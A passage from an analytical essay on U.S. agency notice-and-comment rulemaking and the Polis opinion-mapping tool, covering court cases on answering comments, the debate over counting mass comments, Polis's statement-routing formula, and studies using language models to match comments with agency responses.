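*United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977) is the classic example of a rule that failed in this way. The Food and Drug Administration had set minimum heating times, temperatures and salt levels for smoked fish to prevent botulism. Commenters warned that the process would make smoked whitefish impossible to sell, and some suggested separate requirements for different species. The agency applied its standard to all species and never properly addressed the warning. The appeals court accepted that the agency had the power to regulate botulism in fish, but refused to enforce the rule against a whitefish processor. It objected that the agency had left a vital question unanswered and had not disclosed the scientific data behind the rule, so commenters could not criticise the data.

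A court can strike down a rule partly because the agency failed to answer a single factual point. Mendelson cites *American Forest & Paper Association v. EPA*, in which a trial court struck down an EPA rule in 1996 in part because the agency had not responded to a comment about the amount of water taken in nationally.

The Supreme Court took a demanding view of an agency's duty to answer comments in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). The EPA had written a plan to control air pollution that drifts across state lines, and it based the emission limits on an analysis of what would be cost-effective across 23 states. According to the majority, commenters had asked whether the same limits would still make sense if some of those states dropped out, and the EPA had not adequately answered. By the time the Court ruled, other court orders had taken several states out of the plan. The Court voted five to four to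 pause enforcement during the litigation because it thought the challengers were likely to win, but it did not make a final judgment on the rule. The dissenting justices doubted, among other things, that anyone had raised the objection as specifically as the Clean Air Act requires. The majority and the dissent disagreed about how to read a handful of comments, and neither considered how many people had sent them.

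Courts do not always require a full reply. In *City of Waukesha v. EPA* (2003), another decision Mendelson describes, the judges accepted a "generic" response to scientific studies on radioactive substances in drinking water. The EPA had stated that it had reviewed the documents and already knew and had considered the information. An agency that has already considered the evidence can therefore sometimes answer a technical comment in a sentence or two. These cases can't show how often agencies answer the objections they receive, because people sue over only a small and unusual selection of rules.

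The duty to answer comments also depends on the agency taking comments, and in 2025 the federal government began to make more use of the exceptions that let agencies skip that step. In March the Department of Health and Human Services ended a policy, dating from 1971, of inviting comments on rules about grants, benefits and contracts, which the act exempts. In April a presidential memorandum directed agencies to repeal regulations that they found unlawful under ten recent Supreme Court decisions, and to skip notice and comment where the good-cause exception allowed it. One of the ten was *Ohio v. EPA*, the decision that enforced the duty to answer comments. When an agency lawfully uses an exception, someone who finds a mistake in the rule can still write to the agency, petition for a change or go to court, but has no right to an answer before the rule takes effect.

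### From a pile of comments to a decision

When an agency takes comments, its staff have to turn them into a list of points that need an answer. The work usually starts with duplicates. Interest groups often give their supporters a text to send, and a *mass comment campaign* of this kind can produce hundreds of thousands of nearly identical letters. A tobacco rule in the 1990s brought in more than 700,000 pieces of mail, including over 500 different form letters. Some agencies use software that groups identical and nearly identical comments. In 2021 the Administrative Conference recommended a common tool for all agencies, with search functions that pick out whatever is unique in each comment. That feature is important because a sentence someone adds to a form letter may contain a fact that nobody else has mentioned.

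The conference also suggested that agencies could post one representative copy of a form letter online, provided they explain how people can check that their own copy arrived. It advised agencies to include every copy in any total they report. An agency that does this knows how many people sent each letter, even if its staff read the text only once.

Next, staff divide each comment into separate points. A trade association's submission may challenge the agency's legal authority, its cost estimate and the definition of a key term, each of which needs a different kind of expert. Staff then put the points from all the comments together by issue. Suppose the agency with the chatbot rule receives 12,000 comments, of which 11,400 are copies of one letter complaining about too many warnings. After removing the copies, staff have 601 texts to read. The sorted points might include these:

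| Issue | Comments that raise it | What the agency has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Users stop reading frequent warnings | 11,650 | Whether research supports this, and whether fewer warnings would work better |
| The test costs too much for small companies | 90 | What the test costs, and whether the statute allows an exemption |
| The agency has no authority over free chatbots | 4 | What the statute covers |
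| The test contains no long conversations | 1 | Whether warnings disappear in long conversations |

The agency has to judge the reason in each row. Staff check whether the statute permits the agency to consider it, and then whether the evidence supports it. If the engineer's records are sound, the agency can add long conversations to the test or explain why the shorter test is good enough, perhaps because longer ones would give inconsistent results. Staff review her point this way even though she was the only person to raise it. The 11,650 comments in the first row make one argument about users' behaviour. They also indicate that many people feel strongly about it, which is harder to fit into this kind of review.

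Mendelson illustrates the last step with a Federal Aviation Administration rule on aircraft whose wing fittings were liable to crack. The agency proposed replacing cracked fittings and installing reinforcement kits. A commenter suggested repeated inspections, which would cost less. The agency kept its proposal, explaining that a design change would remove the source of the problem and so protect safety better over the long term. Mendelson considers this a weak reason, but it gives a court something to examine.

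Agencies have less room to make large changes than small ones, because a final rule that is not a logical outgrowth of the proposal needs a new round of comments. Mendelson argues that this gives officials a reason to settle the main questions before publishing a proposal, so that it is often "set in mud, if not concrete" when the public first sees it. A comment that would correct the test can then succeed more easily than one that asks the agency to drop warnings and try something else. But the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee, whom Mendelson also cites, found that agencies did revise rules of a more ordinary kind in response to comments, so some proposals are easier to change than others.

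Agencies and Polis both sort a lot of input into a few groups, but agencies group arguments while Polis groups people. A comment that makes five points can go into five of an agency's issue groups, and two people who disagree about nearly everything can appear in the same group because they noticed the same error. A Polis participant belongs to at most one opinion group.

Each method loses information that the other keeps. The agency's table has no row for people who distrust regulation generally, so officials can't tell from it whether the 90 complaints about cost came from the same group as the 11,650 complaints about warnings. Polis can identify such groups from the votes. But Polis votes don't include reasons, so the software can't show that two groups reject a statement for incompatible reasons, or that one of those reasons is based on a mistake.

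### Whether numbers should matter at all

Agencies therefore have no duty to follow the majority, but the law doesn't settle whether they may give the size of a campaign some weight. In its 2021 recommendation on mass comments, the Administrative Conference expressly declined to say what consideration, "if any", agencies should give to the number of comments on one side. Three of its senior fellows, the law professors Richard Pierce and Nina Mendelson and the think-tank president Randolph May, attached statements on the question.

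Pierce argues that the procedure exists to produce rules based on evidence, so useful comments are rich in data and analysis. A letter that merely declares support or opposition contains neither, and in his view even a million copies of it have no value for the decision. He also says that every scholar who has studied the subject has concluded that the number of comments is not a reliable measure of public opinion. Counting does harm, he adds, because once people believe that numbers matter, companies and advocacy groups will compete to submit the most comments, as they did in the fight over internet regulation in 2017. The comments that contain evidence will then be lost among the rest. He concludes that the number of comments should not, and cannot, be a factor in the decision.

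May broadly agrees. He took part in the same internet proceedings and found that the volume of form comments made it "well-nigh impossible" to search for ones with relevant data. But in The Regulatory Review's *Preventing Mass Comment Wars*, he accepts that an agency may sometimes treat the number of comments as one relevant factor, which Pierce's statement rules out. He also opposes hard limits on form letters. He would rather agency heads explained clearly what kind of comment helps and stopped urging the public to "make noise".

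*Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research that gives some support to the view that mass comments contain little evidence. The research found that individuals tend to send mass comments with little new or specific information, while well-funded organisations tend to file enormous submissions that seem intended to pack the record for later lawsuits. A company can therefore bury useful evidence under its own long documents. The D.C. Circuit's 1987 footnote also applies to these submissions, because it dismissed the length of comments as well as their number.

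Mendelson agrees with Pierce that rulemaking is not a referendum, because commenters may not be representative and because statutes usually require agencies to consider several things besides public opinion. She disputes his first premise, that only evidence is useful. The act lists "views" alongside data and arguments, so an agency can't lawfully refuse to consider them. Many statutes also leave agencies with choices that evidence can't settle. Scientists can estimate how much a limit on arsenic in drinking water will reduce cancer risk, but they can't establish how much risk is tolerable. An agency that manages public land must weigh scenery and recreation against mining and timber. Mendelson finds it odd for agencies to make such choices on the public's behalf while disregarding its preferences.

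How far this argument applies depends on the statute, and most rules fall between two extremes. At one extreme, the law requires the government to rely "solely" on the best scientific and commercial data when deciding whether to list an animal as endangered, so public affection for polar bears is irrelevant, as Mendelson accepts. At the other, the Department of Agriculture banned irradiated food from carrying the organic label based entirely on consumer preference, as shown in "overwhelming public comment". Shoppers' understanding of "organic" was relevant there because the label is meant to inform them.

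Mendelson also argues that an agency can learn something about a person from the form letter they sign. Companies pay lawyers to write their comments, and people still accept that the comments express the companies' views. Similarly, someone who signs a form letter has usually decided that it is close enough to what they think. The sender's identity can matter as well. In The Regulatory Review's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* (2021), Mendelson gives the example of a comment on disability regulations from someone with a prosthetic leg. Software that reduces thousands of letters to one text could hide such details unless staff also look at who signed the letters.

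Her defence of the totals as a measure of opinion is less convincing. She points out that polls typically question only about a thousand people and have trouble with nonresponse, while a campaign may bring in a hundred thousand people. But a random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and no number of volunteers can guarantee similar accuracy, because volunteers may differ from everyone else, so Pierce is right about measurement. *E-Rulemaking and Democracy* (Moxley, 2019) makes the more modest claim that agencies can use online comments as a "political temperature check". That may be enough to tell an official whether a rule will cause an outcry, but it won't show what most people think.

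Mendelson's strongest point is that a large volume of comments should be a "yellow flag" that makes an agency look further, even if the comments don't measure public opinion accurately. She suggests that comments about values deserve special attention when they are numerous, heavily favor one side, are relevant under the statute, are coherent and persuasive, and point in a direction the agency had not considered. The agency would then commission a poll, hold focus groups or convene a randomly selected citizens' jury, and base its decision on what it learned.

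The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration did something like this in 1997, when it was deciding who could have a switch fitted to turn off their car's airbags. About 600 of the 700 comments came from the general public, and almost all of these favoured a free choice. The agency believed that people were overestimating the danger of airbags, and members of its focus groups said that better information would clear up misunderstandings. It then sharply restricted the switches, despite the comments, and started a public information campaign to address the concerns behind them.

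In the early 2000s, the Coast Guard planned live-fire weapons practice on the Great Lakes. According to Mendelson, it thought the plan was justified and posed little risk, did not seriously seek public comment, and abandoned the plan after it met substantial resistance. The agency would have learned of this opposition from earlier comments, even if they contained no data about stray bullets.

Pierce's worry about incentives applies to yellow flags too. If a large campaign can make an agency investigate, organisers still have a reason to run one, but they would gain less from it. The agency would base its decision on the findings of the poll or focus group, and a campaign based on invented support would probably fail at that stage. The cost of investigating every time an organised group reaches some threshold may be a bigger practical problem. Mendelson's other conditions help to limit this,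 particularly the requirement that the comments be persuasive, which means the agency must still judge reasons.

Her examples suggest that agencies seldom go this far voluntarily. In 2002 the National Park Service proposed to allow jet skis in two areas of Assateague National Seashore and ban them from the rest. Of roughly 7,600 comments, 7,264 supported a complete ban and about 170 supported the proposal. The final rule discussed safety and crowding but never addressed the overwhelming preference for a ban. A campaign may have produced many of the comments, so they don't prove that most visitors wanted a ban. But they gave the agency a good reason to ask visitors, or at least to explain why it thought some jet skis should be allowed.

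Mendelson would have courts require agencies to acknowledge such preferences but not to give them a particular weight, which she would leave to Congress and the agencies. Judges are poorly placed to decide how much a preference for quiet beaches should count, and some might substitute their own values. As of 2011, she had found no case in which a court struck down a rule because the agency ignored the values expressed in comments. Under the law at that time, the chatbot engineer was far more likely to force a reply than the thousands of people who objected only because they couldn't stand more warnings.

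Even an agency that wanted to take those thousands into account would have trouble interpreting their letters. The 11,400 copies come from people who agreed with the text. Nobody recorded how many others saw the letter and declined to send it, or read the proposal, thought it reasonable and wrote nothing. Without those numbers, an official can't calculate what percentage of people agreed with the letter. Polis doesn't have this problem among its own participants, because it also records who disagrees or passes.

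## Whether Polis voting reveals a substantive objection

Before anyone can check whether an objection is correct, they have to notice it among perhaps hundreds of other statements. In a Polis conversation, the chance that they notice it depends on who holds the objection and how many voters can understand it.

### An objection shared by a whole opinion group

Polis is good at identifying an objection that sets one opinion group apart. Suppose 17 of the 20 people who dislike strict rules, and 20 of the other 80, agree with the statement "Chatbots already show me so many warnings that I have stopped reading them". Only 37% of participants agree overall, and the group-aware consensus score is 0.21, so the statement will rank low on the consensus list. But its representativeness for the small group is about 3.2, so Polis can use it to describe that group.

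In the Taiwanese conversation about Uber, the statements that best represented the group opposed to Uber were about public safety, lax regulation, unfair competition with taxi companies and a lack of transparency, according to Small and colleagues. Anyone drafting ride-sharing rules could read these as problems that opponents expected the rules to address. The two groups disagreed about whether Uber's drivers were safer, but both strongly supported compulsory liability insurance. The votes therefore also revealed a provision that might meet part of the opponents' objection.

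The drafters would still have to find out what the group meant. "Unfair competition" could refer to licence fees that only taxi drivers pay, or to fares below cost, and these need different remedies. People who click "agree" don't say which one they had in mind.

### An objection held by a few people in every group

An objection is harder to find when the people who hold it don't vote alike on anything else. Suppose ten of the 100 participants use screen readers, eight of them in the large group and two in the small one. One of them submits the statement "This warning makes chatbots unusable with a screen reader". All ten agree, five other people disagree, and the remaining 85, who have never used a screen reader, pass.

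The estimated probability of agreement is 0.11 in the large group and 0.14 in the small one. These are too similar for the statement to count as representative of either group, and the group-aware consensus score is only 0.015. Polis therefore doesn't list the statement as a point of consensus or include it in the description of either group, although everyone with direct experience of the problem agrees with it.

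Different wording might help. Voters who know nothing about screen readers can still judge the statement "Blind people should be able to use a chatbot without a warning interrupting every answer", and many would probably agree. Small and colleagues noticed a similar effect in the Uber conversation. The group opposed to Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. However, the broader statement about blind people leaves out the claim that the proposed warning causes the problem, so officials who see 90% support for it may assume that their draft already complies.

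Importance ratings could help too. Small and colleagues planned in 2021 to let participants mark a statement as important to them, and still described the feature as planned in 2023. If all ten screen-reader users marked their statement as important, it would stand out from one that ten people mildly liked. The report would have to show the ratings of those who agreed with the statement, because an average over all 100 participants would hide the ten again.

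Some statistics are deliberately sensitive to small minorities. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) compares several measures of disagreement among people who rank options. In one example, 5% of people rank an option first out of 15 and everyone else ranks it last. One measure, *divisiveness*, gives this option a score of 14, the same as an option that half the people rank first and half rank last. By contrast, the variance of the ranks is 9.31 for the first option and 49 for the second.

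An organiser can't directly apply the divisiveness measure to Polis data, because it requires data on how people choose among three options at a time, while Polis participants vote on one statement at a time. The measure would also be sensitive enough to pick up a small group of cranks as readily as ten people with a real accessibility problem. An organiser could use it to find objections to examine, but would still have to judge whether they are sound.

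### An objection that only an expert understands

A more basic difficulty for the engineer who found the flaw in the chatbot test is that most voters can't tell whether she is right. She could write, "The test uses only fresh chats, so it misses medical questions asked midway through a long conversation." This fits the character limit and states her claim clearly enough for another engineer, but it leaves out her evidence.

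She may not get a chance to raise the point, because Polis conversations often take place before anyone has written a draft, when there is no test to criticise. Small and colleagues recommend broad prompts, such as "What problems are you facing?", and warn that narrow ones can produce conversations with too little variety. That is sensible for mapping opinion, but a flaw in one clause is a narrow subject. To find it, the organiser would have to publish the draft and ask people what is wrong with it.

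Moderators might also reject her statement. According to University of Melbourne's *Polis conversation moderation*, organisers generally reject factual claims that "can't easily be verified" and ask participants to express views based on their values and experiences instead. This rule can keep misinformation out of a conversation, but a moderator who knows nothing about software testing can't easily verify the engineer's claim either. If she knew about the rule, she might get her claim through by presenting it as experience ("When I test chatbots, the warnings often disappear in long conversations").

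In their 2023 paper on language models, Small and colleagues report that moderators have sometimes removed "perfectly reasonable positions" that challenged the assumptions behind a prompt. The Computational Democracy Project improved its training in response. Small and colleagues also argue that moderators should remove only abusive content and let the software control how often people see everything else. This would protect the engineer from a hasty moderator, but the software can also reduce how often people see her statement.

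### How Polis chooses the next statement

Polis gives each statement a priority, which determines how likely people are to see it. Small and colleagues published the formula:

Priority = [P_agree × (1 − P_pass) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

When a participant is ready for another statement, the software picks one at random from those the person hasn't voted on. A statement with twice the priority is twice as likely to come up.

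P_agree and P_pass are the estimated probabilities that a participant will agree or pass. Polis calculates them from everyone's votes, adding 1 to the count and 2 to the total as it does for the groups. The P_agree term favours statements that might become points of consensus, and the P_pass term penalises those that many people skip. E, the *extremity*, is how far from the centre of the map somebody would land if they agreed with this statement and voted on nothing else. It is large for statements that help tell participants apart.

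N is the number of votes so far, and the last term boosts new statements. It starts at 9, falls to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten, and then approaches 1. Squaring the whole product exaggerates the differences between statements.

Suppose three statements each have 100 votes and an E of 0.2. At that count, the boost for new statements has practically disappeared.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Pass | P_agree | 1 − P_pass | Priority |
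|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's objection | 18 | 12 | 70 | 0.186 | 0.304 | 0.0046 |
| A popular statement in plain words | 75 | 15 | 10 | 0.745 | 0.892 | 0.636 |
| An unpopular statement in plain words | 18 | 82 | 0 | 0.186 | 0.990 | 0.049 |

For the engineer's objection, the calculation is (0.186 × 0.304 × 1.2)² ≈ 0.0046. Someone who has seen neither statement is about 138 times as likely to get the popular one next as the objection.

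The unpopular statement has the same number of supporters as the engineer's, yet people see it more than ten times as often. Passes reduce both the estimated agreement and the second term, so Polis shows people a statement that most of them reject far more often than one that most of them can't judge.

Giving all three statements the same E probably favors the engineer's. Her statement received 70 passes, each counted as 0, which leaves little variation for the map to pick up. It may also be the only statement about testing, and PCA gives more weight to subjects that come up in many statements. Small and colleagues worry in the 2023 paper that someone could exploit this weighting to "smother novel perspectives".

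If the other 99 statements all had the popular statement's priority, a person who voted on 60 would have only about a 0.7% chance of seeing the engineer's statement. This is an extreme case, since real conversations contain many lower-priority statements. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly*, any participant may still see any statement that passes moderation. The formula allows this because the added 1 keeps P_agree above zero.

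The early boost does get her statement seen. With no votes and the same E, it has a priority of 7.29, about 11 times that of the popular one. But if two of the first ten voters agree, one disagrees and seven pass, its priority drops to 0.09, about a seventh of the popular statement's. So perhaps ten or twenty people will see her statement before Polis starts showing it only rarely. If one participant in a hundred knows how companies test chatbots, there is about an 18% chance that 20 random voters include at least one such expert, who can only add one more "agree".

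Polis gives every participant the same relative odds of seeing a statement, although it would make more sense to send technical statements to people who understand them. Small and colleagues explain that the overall totals would be hard to interpret if one opinion group saw a statement more often than another. They suggest that language models might one day predict the missing votes well enough to relax this rule. They also propose a boost for newly emerging topics, which would be a simpler way to help the engineer if the software recognised testing as a separate topic.

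Some copies of the software may not follow the published formula. At one stage of the move from Clojure to Python, the Python code did not yet calculate priorities, and a server without them shows all statements with equal probability. One development version based extremity on the opinion groups instead of the map. The Computational Democracy Project says in its FAQ that priority depends on divisiveness, although the formula also rewards agreement. An organiser who needs to know how often people saw a statement can check its number of votes instead of relying on the formula.

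Turning routing off wouldn't remove the problem, because in a large conversation either an algorithm or a person has to hold some statements back. The 2015 Uber conversation took place before Polis had routing, and at that time Small and colleagues generally advised moderators to limit the number of statements more strictly, to make better use of participants' time.

### What a pass means

The case for showing statements that people often pass on less frequently depends on why they pass. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* treats frequent passes as a sign of unclear phrasing, irrelevance or lack of focus. It also reports "active discussion" about whether people pass on expert opinion because of its technical language.

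The usual interpretation is probably right in most cases. The Computational Democracy Project gives "I am on the bus and looking at the sky while reading this" as an example of an irrelevant statement. Most people would pass on it, and they might pass on the engineer's statement just as often, so the two could look the same in the vote table.

In the interface shown in Small and colleagues' 2023 paper, the pass button is labeled "Pass/Unsure", which doesn't distinguish between the reasons for pressing it. A voter may find the statement badly written or boring, have mixed feelings, or not know the answer. The facilitator's notes in *Facilitating a Polis Conversation* mention the "many valid meanings" of a pass and suggest that people who can't accept a statement as it stands write a corrected version or break it into simpler ones. This works for ambiguous statements but doesn't help a voter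 who lacks the knowledge to judge the claim, for whom passing is the most honest answer.

A contributor to the Polis Exploration group's *Polis experiment lessons* recommends limiting each statement to a single claim, so that more people answer yes or no instead of passing. But an objection often has the form "this is true, and therefore that clause will fail". If a moderator splits it into two statements, people may agree with both without seeing how they are connected.

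Polis's list of statements with more than 30% passes is more useful for finding technical objections. It would include the engineer's statement, with 70% passes, and the screen-reader statement, with 85%. An official who read the list with somebody who knew the subject might find both. The list would also contain jokes, confusing sentences and remarks about the bus, so its readers would still have to check each statement.

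Polis could make the list more informative by asking people why they passed. Many answers of "I don't know enough about this" would suggest that a statement needs an expert, or rewriting if the common answer was "I don't understand the sentence." To keep voting quick, Polis could ask only about statements that many people had already passed on.

### What organisers can do

An organiser could read every statement. A thousand statements of 140 characters come to about 25,000 words, which one person can read in an afternoon. The Uber conversation had fewer than 200 statements before moderation. A careful moderator may read every statement anyway.

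Recognising the important ones is harder. A facilitator with no background in testing could read the engineer's sentence, think it sounded reasonable and move on. A Polis organiser could give different issues to different specialists, as an agency does, but would then be carrying out an agency synthesis with less material than an agency has. If the engineer took part anonymously, the organiser might have no way to ask for her conversation records.

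Organisers can also include expert objections among the seed statements, which helps more people see them because early statements tend to collect more votes than late ones. After speaking to a few engineers, an organiser might write "Tests should include long conversations as well as single questions", which most people could answer. If 85% agreed, officials would know that a longer test was unlikely to be unpopular. They wouldn't know whether warnings disappear in long conversations, because hardly any of those voters would have checked.

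Seeding works only for objections the organiser already knows about, but public input is most valuable when it reveals something the organiser has missed. Writing good seed statements is also "a large burden", according to the contributor to *Polis experiment lessons*. Small and colleagues suggest collecting seeds from social media and archives of past debates. That could bring in arguments people have already made about chatbot warnings in general, but it probably wouldn't reveal an error in a test the agency published last week.

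An organiser could also find out who has relevant experience. According to Small and colleagues, an organiser who embeds Polis in their own website can link participants to identities and other information held there. If participants had given their occupations, the organiser could compare the engineers' votes on the test with everyone else's. Agreement from 16 of 18 engineers would be a much stronger reason to investigate than agreement from 18 unknown people. But it would still be an opinion poll, and one of the two engineers who disagreed might have noticed that a longer test gives unreliable results.

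### Language-model summaries

Someone usually has to turn the results of a Polis conversation into a document that a mayor or minister can use. Small and colleagues estimate that this takes dozens of hours of analysis per conversation. In 2023 they tested whether Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, could do part of the work. They gave it statements and votes from a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in which about 2,000 of roughly 65,000 residents discussed how to make the area a better place to live.

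One of Claude's summaries listed subjects with general agreement, such as traffic, and subjects with mixed views, such as schools. It then added: "A few lighthearted or isolated comments did not show clear agreement or disagreement." If one resident had pointed out a serious mistake in a planned road, that comment could easily have ended up in that sentence, where a reader of the summary couldn't have told it from a joke.

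A later version of Claude could take in all the statements at once, and its summaries explained the two groups' positions in more detail, including their disagreement about the minimum wage and their shared support for better infrastructure. This detail is useful when a whole group holds an objection. It is less useful for the engineer's objection, because the prompts asked for points of agreement and difference between the groups, and hers is neither.

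For conversations too large for the model to read in full, the paper suggests selecting "higher quality" statements first, using the number of passes as one measure. This would probably remove the engineer's statement before it reached the model. A more helpful suggestion is to have the model rate how well a finished summary represents each statement, and to show a human analyst the statements with the lowest ratings. The analyst could then see what the summary had left out. Many omissions would be harmless, so the analyst would still have to pick out the ones that could change the rule.

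Small and colleagues also want participants to comment on summaries of their views, for instance by writing that they don't belong to a group and why. They think this might reveal "expert sub-populations and niche interest groups". Of all their proposals, this comes closest to adding reasons to Polis, because people would explain a position in words. But the comments would be about the summary, not the draft rule, so an engineer would have to notice that the summary omitted the test and say so.

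Connor, who is more sceptical of the whole approach, argues that language models will produce generic statements that nearly anyone can accept, and so create "illusions of consensus". When Small and colleagues asked Claude to write possible consensus statements for Bowling Green, its suggestions included "Education and connectivity for all ages matter." They had not put these suggestions to a vote, but even if every resident agreed with this one, it could not show that a draft rule was wrong. An objection is useful because it is specific, and a model that rewrites statements to please everyone is likely to remove the specifics.

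It isn't clear how far Polis has adopted these ideas. Connor wrote in 2026 that Polis did not use language models, although the Computational Democracy Project was experimenting with them. But Polis's code contains a "narrative report" organised by topic, separate from the older report based on votes. Grouping statements by topic could help an agency send those about testing to a testing specialist, even if only one person mentioned it.

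The 2023 experiments are weak evidence about whether summaries preserve rare but important points. Small and colleagues found that Claude's early summaries matched their own analysis of the data, but a summary can get all the main themes right and still omit the one statement that should lead an agency to change the rule. A more direct test would be to take a draft rule with several known errors, add a statement describing each error to a Polis conversation, and ask officials who had read only the report to name the errors.

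## Whether agencies notice and answer substantive objections

To study whether agencies notice and answer objections, researchers use the public record. They compare public comments with the agency's published replies and with the changes between the proposed and final rule. A direct test isn't possible, because an agency can't publish a rule with deliberate mistakes to see whether its staff act on the comments that point them out. Most studies of this kind covered a few dozen or a few hundred rules. Language models now let researchers cover thousands, but the models make mistakes.

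### Linking comments to responses

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) covers 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026, along with 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final ones. Nearly three quarters of the comments went to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and the researchers have not yet matched those to responses, except in one proceeding used as a check. Their findings on responses come from 11.7 million comments on Regulations.gov, about 71% of which contained text the software could use.

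Language models first split each rule into provisions (single requirements, permissions or bans), each comment into separate claims, and each agency's discussion of the comments into separate responses. Other software grouped nearly identical comments, so that a form letter counted once.

The researchers next had to determine which of about 94,000 responses addressed which of 13.6 million claims. For each response, the software selected the 500 claims closest to it in meaning. A small model scored these pairs, and GPT-5 mini, a language model made by OpenAI, judged every pair that scored above 0.20. At first, GPT-5 mini agreed with human-checked matches 67% of the time, because it treated replies that rejected a comment as not addressing it. Agreement rose to 96% after the researchers explained in the instructions that an agency can address its opponents too.

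The FCC's 2017 proceeding on internet regulation allowed an outside check of the new method because the FCC, unusually, cited individual comments by number. An earlier researcher had recovered about 1,200 links from those citations, and the new method found 88% of them.

Spangher and colleagues linked about 18% of comments to a response. The share of clusters linked to a response ranged from 27% to 87% across agencies, and the EPA's share was 28%. When agencies responded, they agreed with the comment in 25% of cases, partly agreed in 11% and disagreed in 35%. In most of the remaining cases, the agency only acknowledged the comment or the model could not classify the agency's position.

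### What a response rate measures

A response rate of 18% does not necessarily mean that agencies neglect substantive objections, because they have to answer only significant comments, and the researchers had no independent measure of which comments those were. An agency can even raise its response rate while missing the most important objection. In the imaginary rulemaking on chatbot warnings, 11,650 of the 12,000 comments complain about too many warnings, and one, from an engineer, describes the flaw in the test. If the agency answers only the complaint, it has responded to 97% of comments, or 42% of the distinct texts, without dealing with the flaw. Answering only the engineer would deal with it but would count as a response to less than 0.01% of comments and 0.2% of the texts.

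The response rate also depends heavily on which comments are counted. In a subset of 558 rulemakings, Spangher and colleagues found responses to 6.5% of all comments, 17% of the medium and long comments that were not form letters, and 54% of the comment clusters that addressed a particular provision. The last figure is the most relevant to an objection like the engineer's, and it is fairly encouraging, though the software found no response to almost half of those clusters. Some of these probably praised the provision or repeated a point that the agency had answered elsewhere, but others may have raised a good objection that the agency never answered.

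Matching errors make it harder to tell these apart. One of the researchers checked 104 of the models' labels by hand and rejected only five, but they could see each label while judging it, which makes agreement more likely. Only ten of these labels concerned the link between a response and a comment, and two of those were wrong. The paper's main text mentions 50 checked labels for each step, but its appendix lists ten or fewer. The small scoring model also did very badly at a few agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, where there were hardly any true matches to test it on.

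Even a correct match between an objection and a response shows only that the agency wrote something on the point, whether one sentence or ten pages of analysis. Someone who knows the subject has to read both the objection and the response to judge whether the agency answered it well or brushed it off.

### Changes to the text of a rule

If an agency rewrites a clause after someone criticises it, that is better evidence that officials took the criticism seriously. Spangher and colleagues had GPT-5 mini compare 1,000 pairs of comments and final provisions. Agencies had adopted wording from the comment in 10.8% of the pairs where they had modified an existing provision and 26% of the pairs where they had added a new one. In another 11.8% and 32% respectively, the agency dealt with the same concern in its own words. Agencies had adopted wording in 74% of the pairs where they had said they agreed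 with the comment and 2.6% of those where they had disagreed, so an agency that agrees with a comment in the preamble has usually used some of its wording in the rule.

These percentages do not measure the chance that a comment will change a rule, because every pair in the sample involved a provision that the agency had modified or added. Among the rulemakings with both a proposed and a final text, agencies modified about 12,000 of the proposed provisions, kept about 80,000 unchanged and dropped about 70,000. A comment that failed to change one of those 80,000 provisions could not appear in the sample.

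The paper's examples also show that an agency's use of a commenter's wording can mean different things. The Department of Transportation had proposed that airlines tell passengers when staff load and unload their wheelchairs. A commenter suggested that the important case was a wheelchair that had not been loaded. The department appears to have accepted this as a good point, since the final rule requires airlines to tell passengers before the cabin door closes whether the wheelchair is on board and whether it was too big to fit. In an aviation case, a commenter argued that a proposed restricted area would be active on fewer than 36 days a year, so a temporary flight restriction would be more suitable. The Federal Aviation Administration rejected that recommendation and created the restricted area, but used the commenter's number to cap its use at 36 days.

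A person reread 51 cases the model had labelled as borrowed wording and confirmed 80% of them. The same person found borrowed wording in most of the 19 cases the model had labelled as something else. Either the model missed many examples or the reader applied the label too loosely, so the percentages are rough.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, tracked what happened to each requirement in proposed EPA rules. They had 786,197 comments sent to the agency between 2010 and 2022, and chose 36 rulemakings for close study, favouring ones that had attracted a lot of attention. They used a grammar-based program and a language model to split the proposed rules into single obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty. The language model then identified which of 70,075 comments addressed each obligation. Finally, they used a measure of text similarity to classify each obligation as unchanged,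 lightly edited, substantively modified or dropped. Seven rulemakings produced no usable obligations, which left 12,243 obligations from the other 29.

Commenters had addressed only 684 of these obligations, or 5.6%. The EPA revised 69.0% of the 168 obligations that five or more commenters addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. The evidence that comments influenced revisions is weaker when obligations are compared within a single rulemaking. The odds of revision were then 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed obligations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so the data are compatible with no effect. Controversial rules may change more throughout. Most of the revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned, and Fan and Yao suggest that many of them resulted from White House review, second thoughts among the agency's own experts and the risk of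 litigation.

The EPA revised 62.3% of the obligations that had at least one opponent and 68.3% of those that had at least one supporter, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some obligations had both and are counted in both figures, which weakens the comparison. Still, the result is roughly what one would expect from a procedure that does not treat comments as votes.

Fan and Yao looked at 116 heavily discussed obligations that the EPA had either lightly edited or substantively modified. Organisations made up most of the commenters on 87% of the edited obligations and 57% of the modified ones. At face value, individuals were more involved where the EPA made bigger changes.

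This finding is fragile. Regulations.gov removes organisations' names from its bulk data, so the researchers had to guess from comment titles which comments came from organisations. They counted commenters as individuals if the title contained "submitted by" or "on behalf of", although a law firm could easily use either phrase, and counted everyone else as an organisation. Under a stricter definition, only four of 111 obligations had an organisational majority. The number of lightly edited obligations also fell from 58 to 15 when the two researchers read the texts themselves, because the software had treated similar wording as similar meaning, even though changing one number in a sentence can change what a factory has to do. Within a single rulemaking, the researchers again found no clear difference between organisations and individuals.

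Fan and Yao conclude that the inequality arises earlier, because some people are better able than others to find the obligation that affects them and write a specific objection to it. That is plausible, but the data record only where each kind of commenter took part, not why.

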